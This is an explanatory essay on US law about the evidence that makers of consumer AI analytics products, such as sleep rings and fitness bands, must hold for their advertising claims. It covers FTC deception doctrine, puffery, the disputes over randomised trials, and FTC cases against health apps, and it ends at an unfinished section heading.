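# Substantiation standards for claims made by consumer AI analytics products

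## The products, their claims and the law of deceptive advertising

Consumer AI analytics products are devices and apps that turn sensor data about a person into numbers, scores and advice. They include fitness wristbands, smartwatches, smart rings and scales, apps that analyse a golf swing or a run, and chatbots that coach people on training and sleep. Their makers advertise them as accurate, insightful or good for health. In the United States, a company must have evidence for an objective claim before making it, and lawyers call that evidence substantiation. How much evidence the company needs depends heavily on what its advertisement conveys to people, which is hard to judge without knowing what the product does.

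### From light sensor to promised benefit

The Boston company WHOOP sells a wristband that uses photoplethysmography, a technique that detects the pulse with light. Light-emitting diodes on the band's underside shine into the skin, and a sensor measures the light that bounces back. WHOOP explains that blood absorbs more of this light than the surrounding tissue does, so the amount reaching the sensor rises and falls with each pulse. An accelerometer measures motion along three axes. The product bases most of what it tells its wearer about sleep and exertion on data from these two sensors.

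Wrist movement makes the light signal noisy. According to WHOOP's *Research FAQs* (2023), which cover an earlier model of the band, the software first uses the accelerometer to filter out noise. Then, every second, one or more estimators produce a heart rate, each with a likelihood attached. One method finds peaks when the signal is clean, and others look for the dominant frequency over a longer window when it isn't. A smoothing filter keeps one bad second from distorting the rest. Even heart rate, which is about as close to a direct measurement as this product gets, is therefore an estimate.

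The next step, sleep analysis, clearly uses machine learning. The software divides the night into 30-second pieces. For each piece, an algorithm computes the probability that the wearer was awake, in light sleep, in deep sleep or in REM sleep (the stage with rapid eye movements), then assigns the most probable label. With four possible labels, the chosen one could in principle have a probability not far above 25%, and the label alone doesn't show how close the others were. To train the algorithm, WHOOP had volunteers spend a night in a sleep laboratory wearing both the strap and the electrodes of polysomnography, an overnight study that records brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity. The company's data scientists then aligned the two sets of recordings. The strap has no electrodes on the scalp or near the eyes, so the algorithm learned which patterns of pulse, breathing and movement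 tend to accompany each stage.

WHOOP combines these estimates into a score called Recovery, which runs from red (1–33%) through yellow to green (67–99%). WHOOP lists resting heart rate, breathing rate, sleep and heart rate variability (the variation in time between beats) as inputs. On its Indian website, the company also lists blood oxygen and skin temperature, and says heart rate variability has by far the biggest influence. The software scores people against their own baseline. In WHOOP's example, a resting heart rate of 50 can mean lower readiness for someone whose normal rate is in the low 40s, even though 50 may look excellent.

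An error at one step can affect the next. In 2023 WHOOP took its nightly variability reading from a five-minute stretch, usually at the end of the last period of deep sleep. This reading counts most towards the score. The software had to identify deep sleep first, so a mistake about the stage could shift the reading to another part of the night.

The app then turns the morning's Recovery into a recommended level of exertion for the day. It also uses a quite different kind of AI, generative AI, for WHOOP Coach, which answers questions in writing. WHOOP tells readers that the Recovery score helps them "train smarter and more efficiently", and cites a 2020 study in which runners who adjusted their workouts to their Recovery had fewer injuries and gained as much fitness in less training time.

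*Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* (Lepley, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same general path, from sensor to signal to algorithm to a physiological or behavioural construct to a decision. It separates several questions that advertising tends to treat as one: whether the sensor captures the pulse, whether the algorithm converts that signal correctly, whether the output represents the thing it is named after, and whether any of this holds up outside the laboratory. Evidence that the sensor captures the pulse does not answer the other questions.

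Sports products use various sensors to estimate things they don't measure directly. A swing analyser for golf or tennis reads acceleration and rotation at the wrist or on the club or racket, reconstructs the movement and suggests a correction. Shot trackers infer from motion, location or video that a shot took place and where the ball went. Training load, a measure of accumulated exertion, combines several physiological and behavioural inputs into one number. Lepley and colleagues explain that a watch typically estimates aerobic fitness by pairing running speed from satellite positioning with heart rate and extrapolating towards an estimated maximum heart rate. A race predictor can use that estimate to predict a finishing time for a distance the runner may never have raced.

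### Five kinds of claim

Makers can advertise any point on this path, and evidence that supports a claim at one point may be useless at another, so it helps to separate five kinds of claim. The real advertising lines below come from WHOOP, including its app-store listing, and from the smart-ring maker Oura. Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed for a ring buyer in *Surber v. Oura*, reproduces the Oura lines.

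| Kind of claim | What the advertiser is asserting | A real line |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement claim | The product measures or estimates something, often with a stated accuracy | Oura: "95% Sleep Staging Accuracy compared to clinical sleep lab" |
| Score claim | A composite number, which no instrument measures directly, means something | WHOOP on Recovery: "a daily measure of how prepared your body is to perform" |
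| Advice claim | The recommendations are personalised, expert or reliable | WHOOP on its Coach: "highly personalized, on-demand answers" |
| Benefit claim | Using the product improves fitness, sleep, health or performance | Oura: "Brighter moods, better energy, improved immunity— it all starts with sleep" |
| AI-capability claim | The product's AI can do something, or does it well | WHOOP on its Coach: "generates responses on everything from training plans to why you're feeling tired" |

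Exaggeration of the last kind is called AI washing. Fleischaker (2026) finds in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that federal regulators and self-regulators have both increased their scrutiny of it.

Marketing copy usually combines claims from more than one row of the table. Oura offers an in-depth analysis of the wearer's sleep "so you can improve your habits and transform how you feel", which joins a measurement claim to a benefit claim. The benefit line in the table is also ambiguous. Read literally, it is about the benefits of sleep, which nobody disputes, but on a page that sells a sleep tracker, a reader may well take it to mean that the ring will improve their mood.

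### Who polices the claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal agency that acts against deceptive advertising, although a federal appeals court threw out one of its in-house false-advertising orders in spring 2026 (Simpson Thacher, *The Ad Standard*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but it does not regulate general wellness products (low-risk products for healthy living) as medical devices. State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer protection statutes, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) considers this enforcement a real financial risk for companies that have profited from AI washing. Private plaintiffs, usually buyers in class actions and sometimes competitors, sue for money and for orders to stop the advertising. The National Advertising Division (NAD) of BBB National Programs, the industry's self-regulatory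 body, reviews advertisements after a competitor's challenge or on its own initiative and recommends changes.

### What makes an advertisement deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" but does not define deception. The FTC (1983) did so in its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress that summarized the main principles from decided cases. The FTC (2016) restated the statement's three-element test in the Federal Register.

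Deception requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled. In guidance on health products from December 2022, its staff wrote that the law looks to what consumers understand, whatever the marketer intended, so a founder who sincerely believes in a readiness score can still advertise it deceptively. An omission counts when people need the missing fact to avoid being misled by the rest of the advertisement. The staff give the example of a weight-loss supplement whose trial participants also dieted and exercised. Quoting the average loss without mentioning the diet is deceptive, even though the figure is correct. A sleep tracker whose accuracy figure came only from healthy young sleepers could raise a similar problem if its maker sold it to people who sleep badly.

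Under the second element, the FTC judges an advertisement by how a reasonable consumer would understand it. Advertisers aren't liable for every silly misreading, such as the FTC's old example of a person who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable without being the most common one, and if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the advertiser is liable for the false one. When a company aims at a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the message. The 1983 statement contrasts terminally ill patients, who may be especially open to exaggerated cures, with doctors reading about a prescription drug. The same line about sleep stages might therefore mean one thing in a brochure for sports scientists and another in a social-media post aimed at exhausted parents.

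The third element, materiality, is whether the claim is likely to affect what people buy or do. This will seldom be hard to show for these products, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims that significantly involve health or concern a product's central characteristics. Where no presumption applies, the evidence it accepts includes a higher price than that of a comparable product without the advertised feature.

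In its 1983 statement, the FTC also wrote that it would look closely before bringing a case over cheap, frequently purchased goods that buyers can easily judge for themselves, since a seller who needs repeat customers has little reason to lie. That reasoning hardly applies to sleep rings, because they cost hundreds of dollars, people buy one every few years, and no one can check from memory how long they spent in deep sleep.

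### Express claims, implied claims and net impression

An express claim, such as "95%", states its message directly. An implied claim suggests its message through images, a product name or the placing of two phrases side by side. Advertisers are equally responsible for both. In one of the FTC staff's examples, a brochure for a weight-loss product shows doctors in white coats, microscopes and a stack of medical journals. The brochure doesn't mention a trial, but readers would still probably conclude that trials had proved the product effective.

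To find implied claims, the agency considers the net impression of the whole advertisement, or in the words of the 1983 statement, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". An advertisement can therefore mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Oura, for example, advertises "25+ PhDs working across an in-house interdisciplinary science team". The FTC staff discuss a very similar line, a vitamin advertisement stating that 90% of cardiologists take the product, and conclude that it probably also implies that the vitamin benefits the heart. Even if Oura's head count is right, the line probably also implies, when placed next to an accuracy figure, that the science behind the figure is solid.

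The agency sometimes needs a consumer survey to establish an implied meaning, but it can often determine the meaning from the ad itself. Context can also narrow a claim. The baby-monitor maker Nanit invited parents to "Get a total view of baby's wellness", and its competitor Owlet objected to the line. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Smart Baby Monitor Challenged Messages Not Conveyed* (2026) reports that NAD sided with Nanit. Because Nanit had used the broad word "wellness" beside a description of what its device offers, NAD did not think parents would take it as a promise about every aspect of a child's health.

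### Why a disclaimer in the manual seldom helps

Companies often disclose a product's limits in writing. Whether the disclosure helps them depends on its placement and content.

The FTC's position since 1983 has been that accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. If a deceptive claim brings a buyer to the seller, the seller may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. Buyers usually see a manual packed in the box only after they have paid. Online, the FTC's staff say a necessary disclosure should be unavoidable, which they think rules out a hyperlink because people can choose not to click it. They also judge a disclosure by its effect, so it fails if a significant minority of consumers are still misled.

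A disclaimer also cannot undo a claim made in the headline. The staff describe a phone app advertised in its listing with the claim that flashing lights would improve acne. Directly below, the listing included a disclaimer, in type of the same size and colour, that the app was for entertainment only and not for treating any medical condition. The disclaimer was hard to miss but still ineffective, because it contradicted the claim.

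WHOOP's app-store listing is a less clear-cut case. It describes scores and coaching at length, then closes by stating that the company's products are "not medical devices" and that all content is for "general informational purposes only". The first statement may help WHOOP answer a charge that it promised to diagnose disease. It has no bearing on whether Recovery shows how ready someone is to train, because claims about a wellness product can also be false. The second statement is hard to reconcile with an offer of "highly personalized" answers based on the user's biometric data.

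Oura has conceded in a blog post that its ring "does not measure electrical brain activity or eye movements". Surber's lawyers treat this as an admission that contradicts the accuracy figures, but a device could often agree with a sleep laboratory without measuring what the laboratory measures. A better objection is that someone who sees "95%" on the product page has no particular reason to look for the blog post. TechRepublic's *Oura Ring's AI Sleep-Tracking Claims Face Legal Scrutiny in Proposed Class Action* reports that Oura stands behind its accuracy claims and stresses that the ring is no replacement for a clinical sleep study.

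Disclosures work when they clarify a claim and appear next to it. For nasal strips that reduce snoring, the FTC's staff would probably accept a statement that the strips do not treat sleep apnoea if it appeared beside the snoring claim in type of the same size.

### Claim or puffery

Puffery is praise too vague for anyone to test or rely on. The law doesn't treat it as a factual claim, so the advertiser needs no evidence for it. In a lawsuit over its sleep trackers, Fitbit argued that its packaging's promise to track "Hours slept", "Times woken up" and "Sleep quality" was puffery. Judge James Donato disagreed, according to Manatt's *Court Awake To Plaintiff's Deceptive Sleep-Tracking Claims Against Fitbit*. He found that those phrases made measurable claims about what the product does, unlike "Know yourself, live better", which he gave as an example of an empty tagline. This was an early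 ruling on whether the case could go ahead, and it didn't decide whether the trackers worked.

The FTC also asks whether ordinary consumers would take the words seriously, so measurability isn't quite the whole test. It once refused to excuse an advertisement that called a television aerial an "electronic miracle". The phrase can't be measured, but it appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

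Oura's "Built for accuracy" is a borderline case. Alone, it describes an aim, and a court could reasonably treat it like "Know yourself, live better". Next to a percentage, it acts more as support for a factual claim. Oura's "Unparalleled Accuracy" is riskier because it can be read to mean that no rival is as accurate. NAD treated Nanit's "smartest baby monitor" as that kind of comparison and found the support inadequate.

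Oura's "95% accurate" is an express, numerical claim of fact, and the law presumes it is material. It is unclear from the wording whether the percentage counts nights, minutes or sleep stages, and in 2022 the company advertised 79% agreement with polysomnography across four stages. If reasonable buyers could understand the newer figure in more than one way, Oura needs support for each of those readings.

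Surber's lawyers use "clinical-grade" to sum up Oura's message, but the phrase doesn't appear in the Oura lines they quote. An advertiser who did use it would have trouble calling it puffery. It has no fixed technical meaning, but it invites comparison with equipment that clinicians rely on, and people take such comparisons seriously. The FTC's staff read "clinically tested ingredient" on a sports drink's website as a claim that tests had proved the benefit and that the drink would deliver it.

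"Personal insights" is a less specific claim. Oura calls its insights "deeply personal", and no one could measure "deeply". But "personal" has some factual content, because it implies that the output depends on the wearer's own data. A product that scores people against their own baseline can probably support that claim, but one that sends everyone the same tip about caffeine can't. The word "personal" alone hardly implies that the insight is any good.

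NAD treated "AI-powered" as a claim that needed a reasonable basis when it reviewed a baby monitor that Horizon Brands advertised as an "AI-Powered Smart Baby Monitor Solution" (BBB National Programs, 2025). Evidence about the AI chip in the camera, together with product inspection reports, was enough. This standard is easy to meet because the monitor only had to contain working AI. Horizon had more trouble supporting its claims about what the AI could do. In Horizon's tests, laugh detection was about 89% accurate and cry detection about 78%, but NAD found the testing too limited to support the claims as they appeared. The camera also had to be a certain distance from the infant, with the infant in the frame, and NAD recommended that Horizon disclose such limits clearly and conspicuously.

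## How much evidence an advertiser must hold in the United States

Horizon had test results for its baby monitor's laugh and cry detection, but NAD found them insufficient. How much testing is enough depends on a rule that the FTC developed over decades of cases. The rule starts from an argument about what people assume when a company states a fact.

### Why a true claim can still break the law

In 1972 the FTC decided a case against the drug company Pfizer over a product for minor burns and sunburn. According to a law-review note, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, the agency warned that a claim made without a reasonable basis would violate Section 5 even if it was true and the product worked as advertised. This is a strange result for a law against deception, because it isn't obvious who has been deceived if the remedy works.

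In its policy statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) reasons that an objective claim conveys, usually by implication, that the advertiser has grounds for it. This matters to buyers, who would be less likely to rely on a claim if they knew the advertiser had no good reason to believe it. A company that lacks grounds when its advertisement runs therefore misleads people about something material, even if the claim turns out to be true.

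The premise about buyers is hard to deny for a device that costs hundreds of dollars. The argument depends more on the premise about the unspoken message, which is an assumption about consumers. The FTC wrote that it "assumes" people expect a reasonable basis unless the advertisement or other evidence indicates a different expectation, and it accepts consumer surveys as evidence of what people expect. The assumption seems safe for a figure such as "95%", since few people would expect a company to print a percentage without having counted something.

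The evidence has to exist before the advertisement runs, because the deception concerns what the company knew. A ring maker that publishes an accuracy figure in January and runs the sleep-laboratory study in June breaks the law from January, even if the study confirms the figure. The FTC may consider the later study when it decides whether to sue, how serious the gaps in the earlier evidence were, and how broad an order should be. It conceded that suing over a claim since proved true would often be inappropriate.

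The FTC can try to prove either that a claim is false or that the advertiser had no grounds for making it. If it charges that the claim is false, evidence from any date can help settle the matter. Lack of grounds will often be easier to prove than falsity for a proprietary score, because only the company has the formula and data.

### Six factors and two claims

If an advertisement doesn't mention a particular level of proof, the amount required depends on six considerations known as the Pfizer factors. FTC staff explain them in the December 2022 *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which also contains the acne-app example. The table applies them to two claims a smartwatch maker might make: that the watch counts steps, and that it estimates blood pressure without a cuff.

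| Factor | Step count | Blood-pressure estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Type of product | A general fitness aid | A health-related product, which needs relatively strong support |
| Type of claim | The wearer can check it by counting 200 steps | The wearer needs a cuff to check it, and blood pressure varies naturally |
| Benefit of a truthful claim | Modest: a rough idea of daily activity | Large: it could alert people who don't know their pressure is high |
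| Cost of developing evidence | Low: film volunteers walking and count their steps | Higher, but feasible: compare the watch with cuff readings in many people, including some with high pressure |
| Consequences of a false claim | A wrong total and a wasted purchase | Someone with high pressure may put off treatment |
| What experts consider reasonable | Probably a check across ordinary walking speeds and styles | Probably a study that follows a recognised protocol for blood-pressure monitors |

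The factors have no fixed weights, and they can support different standards of evidence for the same claim. An accurate blood-pressure estimate would do a lot of good, which is a reason to allow the claim on less evidence, but an inaccurate one could do serious harm. The staff weigh the benefit of a claim together with the cost of testing it, so that expensive research doesn't keep valuable information from the public, but they add that high costs don't entitle a company to claim whatever it likes. The cost of testing would do little to lower the standard for a large watch company, which can afford to compare its estimates with cuff readings.

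Expert opinion will probably matter most in a dispute over a blood-pressure claim. The FTC gives great weight to the accepted norms of the relevant research field, and great deference to any existing standard from a body such as the FDA. An advertiser of a blood-pressure estimate would therefore benefit from consulting a hypertension researcher before writing the advertisement.

### Claims that state their own proof

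The Pfizer factors generally don't apply when an advertiser states or implies how much proof exists. "Clinically validated" is an establishment claim, a claim that tests or studies prove something. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the rules for such claims in *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015). If the advertiser names a specific kind of evidence, it must hold that evidence. If it only suggests scientific proof, with words such as "medically proven" or with pictures, it needs enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community.

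The reasoning is the same as for the general duty, except that the ad itself now indicates what evidence supports the claim, so the FTC doesn't have to assume what consumers expect. A modest test might be enough for a plain step-count claim, but a maker that calls the same step counter "clinically validated" must hold the stronger evidence that phrase implies.

Even a sound study may not support the claim. In one of the staff's examples, a controlled study shows that brain-training software improved performance on three laboratory tests of working memory. The company advertises the software as "clinically proven to improve memory", beside a picture of a man trying to remember where he left his keys. The study doesn't support that claim because forgetting one's keys involves a different type of memory, which it didn't test. A watch maker would have a similar problem if it had validated only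 heart rate readings but put "clinically validated" above a list of features that included sleep stages.

POM advertised its products as "backed by $34 million in medical research" and described some studies as "preliminary" or "promising". The FTC concluded that those adjectives didn't correct the impression of proof, because the advertisements otherwise presented the results in glowing terms. It said it might have decided differently if POM had disclosed that the evidence was inconclusive. A company with weak evidence can therefore reduce what it has to prove by plainly admitting the weakness.

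### Competent and reliable scientific evidence

For claims about the efficacy or safety of health-related products, FTC staff take the factors to require competent and reliable scientific evidence. This means tests, analyses, research or studies that experts in the relevant disease, condition or function have conducted and evaluated objectively, and that the profession generally accepts as yielding accurate and reliable results. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality and quantity when considered alongside all other relevant research, so a company can't rely on a favourable study and ignore the rest.

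Testimonials never meet the standard. The staff give the example of an app whose customers say their insomnia disappeared in less than a week. The customers may be honest, but their insomnia might have gone away without the app.

The definition doesn't mention any study design. The FTC and advertisers have argued for years about whether it requires a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to use a product or not and compares their outcomes.

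### The dispute over randomised trials

The 2022 guidance replaced a 1998 guide to advertising dietary supplements. Villafranco, Wolff and colleagues (2022), in *Misguided*, describe the old guide as deliberately flexible. It called well-controlled human studies the most reliable evidence but set no formula for the number or type of studies. In 2022, FTC staff wrote that health benefit claims will generally need randomised, controlled human testing. Villafranco and colleagues, whose law firm was then representing a company in a case about this issue, call the change a stark departure. By contrast, Cooley's *FTC Revises Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023) says the basic legal framework had not materially changed in 24 years.

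Both accounts are partly right. The definition of the standard didn't change, but the staff used to call trials the best kind of evidence and now call them the kind they expect, and the FTC announced "more emphasis" on trials. Villafranco and colleagues overstate the change when they write that nothing else will now suffice, because the staff still accept high-quality observational research where experts consider it an adequate substitute and a trial isn't feasible. The maker of a sleep app could seldom use that exception, because it could usually run a trial by assigning some people to use the app and others not to.

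The guidance doesn't have the force of law, so a company that disagrees with it can argue against it in court. Courts have reached different results, largely because they were answering different questions.

*FTC v. QT* concerned the Q-Ray "ionized" bracelet, which its sellers promoted as a cure for chronic pain. The trial court held that health claims require at least one well-conducted, placebo-controlled, randomised, double-blind trial (Tushnet, 2006). In 2008 the Seventh Circuit upheld the judgment of about $16 million but rejected that general rule. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that nothing in the FTC Act requires such trials (FindLaw, *Federal Trade Commission v. QT, Inc*). He gave the example of a bandage treated with iodine. Its seller could claim that it reduces the risk of infection without running a trial, because it keeps dirt out of a cut and kills some bacteria.

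The bracelet's sellers had no comparable explanation, and they had told customers its pain relief was "test-proven". That claim required a reliable test with statistically significant results. In the study they relied on, "active" and "inactive" bracelets reduced pain by the same modest amount, as a placebo effect would. The comparison suggests that a maker of consumer AI products who can explain a benefit through accepted physiology is in a better position than one who only points to a secret algorithm.

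In *POM Wonderful*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FTC's demand for trials, at least for claims about disease. POM had claimed that its products treated, prevented or reduced the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. Medical researchers testified that specialists would require randomised, controlled trials to establish such effects. A control group lets researchers separate the product's effect from the placebo effect and the passage of time, and random assignment makes the groups similar at the start. The court found that this testimony supported the FTC's conclusion that POM needed at least one such trial.

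The FTC had also ordered POM to have evidence from two trials before making any future disease claim. The court held that this violated the First Amendment, under which a restriction on advertising must reasonably fit its purpose, and reduced the requirement to one trial. The FTC's experts had testified that one trial could be enough for the prostate and erectile dysfunction claims. The court left the FTC free to require two trials where it could justify them.

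The FTC expressly declined to decide how much evidence general health claims need, and noted that claims might need less if they don't assert cause and effect. Its order against POM required competent and reliable scientific evidence for future claims about general health benefits, but didn't specifically require trials. Many claims about the benefits of wearables, such as "better energy", fall into this less settled area.

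Later in 2015, a federal court in New Jersey decided *United States v. Bayer*. An earlier consent decree required Bayer to hold competent and reliable scientific evidence, and the court held that this wording didn't require a clinical trial. Villafranco and colleagues think the ruling matters because the decree used the same definition that the FTC applies to everyone else. They say Bayer regularly reviewed clinical studies of specific probiotic strains for its digestive-health claims. The FTC's staff reply that the court decided only whether Bayer had violated a particular decree. They cite *FTC v. Roca Labs* (2018), in which a Florida court rejected the comparison with Bayer and required a clinical trial for weight-loss claims. The staff are right that *Bayer* doesn't prevent the agency from requiring a trial in another case. But the decision shows that the standard's wording doesn't itself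 require one, so the agency needs evidence that experts in the field would.

On this reading, *QT* and *POM* are compatible. The statute doesn't require trials, but a company without one lacks a reasonable basis if experts would insist on a trial for its particular claim. Another passage in *QT* is harder to reconcile with the 1984 statement. Easterbrook wrote that the FTC has the burden of proving statements false, whereas the 1984 theory allows the agency to win by proving that the advertiser had no grounds for them. The *QT* decision didn't depend on that difference, because the trial court had found that almost everything the sellers said about the bracelet was false.

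The outcome also depends on who weighs the expert testimony. In *POM*, the D.C. Circuit deferred to the FTC's findings and refused to choose between the two sides' witnesses. In spring 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out an in-house FTC order over TurboTax's advertising of "free" tax filing. Simpson Thacher reports that the court held that the Constitution requires the FTC to bring false-advertising cases in federal court. For now, the ruling applies only in that circuit. A trial court there will hear the experts first, and the appeals court will have no FTC findings to defer to.

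### Whether a trial suits a measurement claim

A randomised trial would usually be the wrong way to test a measurement claim. Suppose a company gives sleep rings to 500 people chosen at random from 1,000, and after three months the ring wearers report sleeping better than the others. This is evidence about the benefits of owning a ring, but not about whether the ring identifies deep sleep correctly. The wearers might have gone to bed earlier because the ring reminded them to, even if its sleep stages were mostly wrong. A very accurate ring also might not improve anyone's sleep.

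To test the measurement, researchers need to have people wear the ring and the reference equipment on the same night, then compare the two records. This design can satisfy the FTC's definition, which requires methods that the profession accepts as accurate and reliable. The staff's general demand for trials applies only to claims about health benefits. The court decisions they cite for it involve disputes over how treatments for conditions such as excess weight, erectile dysfunction and pain affect the body.

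The guidance covers health apps, health equipment and diagnostic tests by name, but it doesn't set a separate standard for accuracy claims. Its app examples concern benefits: clearer skin, better memory and relief from insomnia. In one example, the marketer of an online brain-training program quotes a medical institution's real recommendation that people keep their minds active. The staff say the marketer still needs human research on its own program, with appropriate measures of memory. A coaching app that cites general advice about the value of exercise or regular sleep would also lack evidence about the app itself.

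Several of the staff's principles for judging trials apply equally to accuracy studies. Researchers should write the protocol in advance and report all the results, and the participants should resemble the company's customers. The evidence must also concern the product on sale. In one example, an advertiser can't rely solely on trials of another botanical extract because its own has a different chemical profile. Similarly, a company that substantially changes its sleep algorithm may no longer be selling the product it tested.

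### The cost of asking for too much or too little

Any standard of proof will sometimes block true claims and let false ones through. Suppose p is the probability that a claim is true given the available evidence, B is the benefit to the public of hearing it if it is true, and H is the harm if it is false. Allowing the claim does more good than harm on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or equivalently when p is greater than H/(B + H). If the harm and the benefit are equal, the claim should be more likely true than false. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it should be more than 90% likely to be true. Nobody can measure B and H precisely, but the formula shows why claims about step counts and blood-pressure estimates need different amounts of evidence.

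Critics of strict standards emphasise that such rules can keep true claims from consumers. The D.C. Circuit gave this reason for rejecting POM's two-trial rule. The court reasoned that even if a large, excellent trial showed that a supplement prevented a serious disease, and other research supported the result, the order would have kept the company from telling consumers so without a misleading disclaimer. Easterbrook argued that it makes no sense to spend $1 million verifying a claim that is worth only $10,000 if true. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* that the original advertisements making health claims for breakfast cereals led rivals to compete on health, which taught the public about nutrition, and that an error would have done little harm.

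Defenders of strict standards point to the harm false claims do to buyers. The consumer group Public Citizen supported the FTC in *POM*, arguing that the agency's preference for trials leaves companies room to use developing science while protecting people from misleading disease claims. Easterbrook also recognized that buyers of the $200 bracelet might have skipped cheaper treatments that worked better. Lax standards also hurt honest competitors. If one company pays for a sleep-laboratory study and reports 79% agreement, while its rival advertises 95% without a proper test, the company that paid for the study looks worse.

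The case against strict standards is strongest for benefits that take years to appear, because a trial may be impractical. It is much weaker for measurement claims, because a company can compare a sleep-tracking ring with polysomnography in a night or two per volunteer. Requiring the company to test before it advertises will therefore seldom keep a useful and accurate device off the market.

### Xlear's challenge to the duty itself

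Xlear, a Utah company that makes nasal sprays, has disputed that advertisers must hold evidence for their claims at all. The FTC sued it in 2021, alleging that it had advertised its spray for use against COVID-19 without adequate support. The government dropped the case in March 2025. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that a central question in the case was whether the FTC Act requires substantiation. Xlear argued that the Act contains no such language.

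In June 2025 Xlear sued the FTC, arguing that the FTC Act has never made a claim unlawful "merely because it is, in the FTC's opinion, 'unsubstantiated'" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Hygiene Product Company Sues FTC Over Health Claim Requirements*, 2025). Xlear relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that reduced the deference courts give to agencies' interpretations of statutes. It also argued that the FTC chills protected speech by making advertisers prove their claims. That month Xlear joined the Alliance for Natural Health USA's *Petition for Issuance of Orders Limiting FTC Enforcement Discretion* (2025), which asks the agency to renounce any power to demand a particular kind or amount of evidence before a company advertises.

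The court dismissed the lawsuit on July 27, 2026, because it wasn't ripe, meaning there was no concrete dispute to decide yet. Tushnet (2026), in *challenge to FTC's substantiation requirement isn't yet ripe*, explains that Xlear was asking about advertisements it had not yet made, and that whether an advertisement deceives people depends on its content. Xlear described its suit as a challenge to the requirement in general, but such a challenge required it to show that the Act never requires substantiation for a health claim, and it didn't. The court also held that the FTC's policy statements don't determine anyone's rights or obligations. This protected the FTC from the lawsuit, but it means the agency can't win a case merely by pointing to its own statement or guidance.

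Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) note in *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed* that the dismissal was without prejudice, so Xlear may refile. The court didn't decide whether the Act imposes the duty, whether the FTC may insist on randomised trials, or how *Loper Bright* affects the older decisions. Gordon and colleagues expect some other company to raise these issues when defending itself against the FTC. Tushnet thinks the issue is already ripe in litigation over gender-affirming care before a federal court in Texas.

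If a court reaches the merits, Xlear's point about the statute's wording may not be enough. The FTC argues that unsupported claims are deceptive because consumers assume there is support. Because this argument is mainly about what consumers believe, a judge could accept it without deferring to the agency's reading of the law. The FTC's position would be weaker if the judge wanted evidence that consumers make this assumption, or that they expect a randomised trial in particular.

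The 2022 guidance was still in place in August 2026, when Gordon and colleagues advised advertisers to keep following it. The FTC was also still enforcing the duty to hold evidence. In July it finalised a settlement over a supplement advertised as "clinically proven" to make children taller, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026). But the agency has fewer staff for this work. A former FTC official told KFF Health News that the division that first acted against Xlear had lost at least a quarter of its staff since President Trump took office.

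## Government cases on health apps and AI products

Since 2015 the FTC has settled a series of cases over health apps and AI products whose advertising resembles that of wearables, nearly always before a judge weighed the company's evidence. The complaints therefore contain allegations, which the companies typically neither admitted nor denied, and each order binds only the company and the people connected with it. The orders are still useful because in them the FTC specifies the evidence the company must have before it makes the claim again.

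### Apps that claimed to measure something

The apps MelApp and Mole Detective rated a user's risk of melanoma as low, medium or high, based on a photograph of a mole and other details the user entered. The FTC's main charge, in February 2015, was that the marketers had advertised these ratings as accurate, even for early melanoma, without adequate evidence. When the last Mole Detective defendant settled, the FTC announced that it had found no scientific evidence that the app could assess the risk accurately, which is a weaker claim than saying the app was usually wrong.

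Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen voted against both cases. The trade magazine Happi (2015) quotes her as seeing little reason to think that consumers expected the apps to match a dermatologist, since the advertisements never offered them as a substitute for an examination. She may have been right about what the advertisements conveyed. But someone who sees a mole rated "low" has to decide whether to visit a doctor, so even a modest promise to assess risk implies that the rating is informative.

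The FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* with Mole Detective's original developer requires blinded human testing on a representative range of skin lesions, under the conditions in which people use the app. It doesn't demand a dermatologist's accuracy or set any other minimum score. How well the app has to perform depends on what its seller wants to claim.

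The FTC went further in its case against Aura Labs, alleging that the company's Instant Blood Pressure app didn't work as promised. The FTC quotes Aura's advertising as saying "Measure blood pressure with just your phone." Users put a finger over the phone's camera lens and held the base of the phone over the heart. According to the FTC, Aura claimed the app could replace an arm cuff and was just as accurate, but its readings were significantly less accurate. Sales came to more than $600,000 in a year.

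The FTC's *Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2016) defines "measure" to include approximating, estimating and predicting, so Aura can't avoid the order by calling its app's number an estimate. The order also covers claims implied by a product's name, which matters here because Aura's app is called Instant Blood Pressure.

Breathometer sold breathalysers that worked with a smartphone. Fortune (2017) reports that the company advertised "government-lab grade testing" and called its Breeze model a "law-enforcement grade product", and that the FTC alleged neither claim was true. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, quotes the FTC's allegation that the company had mostly tested its first model at a blood alcohol level of 0.02%, although the legal limit for drivers is 0.08%. A device that is accurate at 0.02% can still be wrong at 0.08%, where a driver most needs an accurate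 reading. Similarly, tests on people sitting still would not support advertising a heart rate sensor to sprinters.

The Breeze often understated blood alcohol, which is the dangerous direction for an error. In a statement published by the FTC, Ohlhausen notes that the agency also accused Breathometer of learning about accuracy problems and waiting more than a year to tell customers. The FTC called that delay unfair, a separate charge from deception. So a company that finds a fault in a measurement people rely on for their safety may have to warn customers promptly as well as rewrite its advertisements.

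Ohlhausen supported this order but wrote that it did not set a standard for the whole industry. She warned that demanding more proof than a claim needs could raise the price of useful devices or keep them off the market.

### Apps that promised improvement

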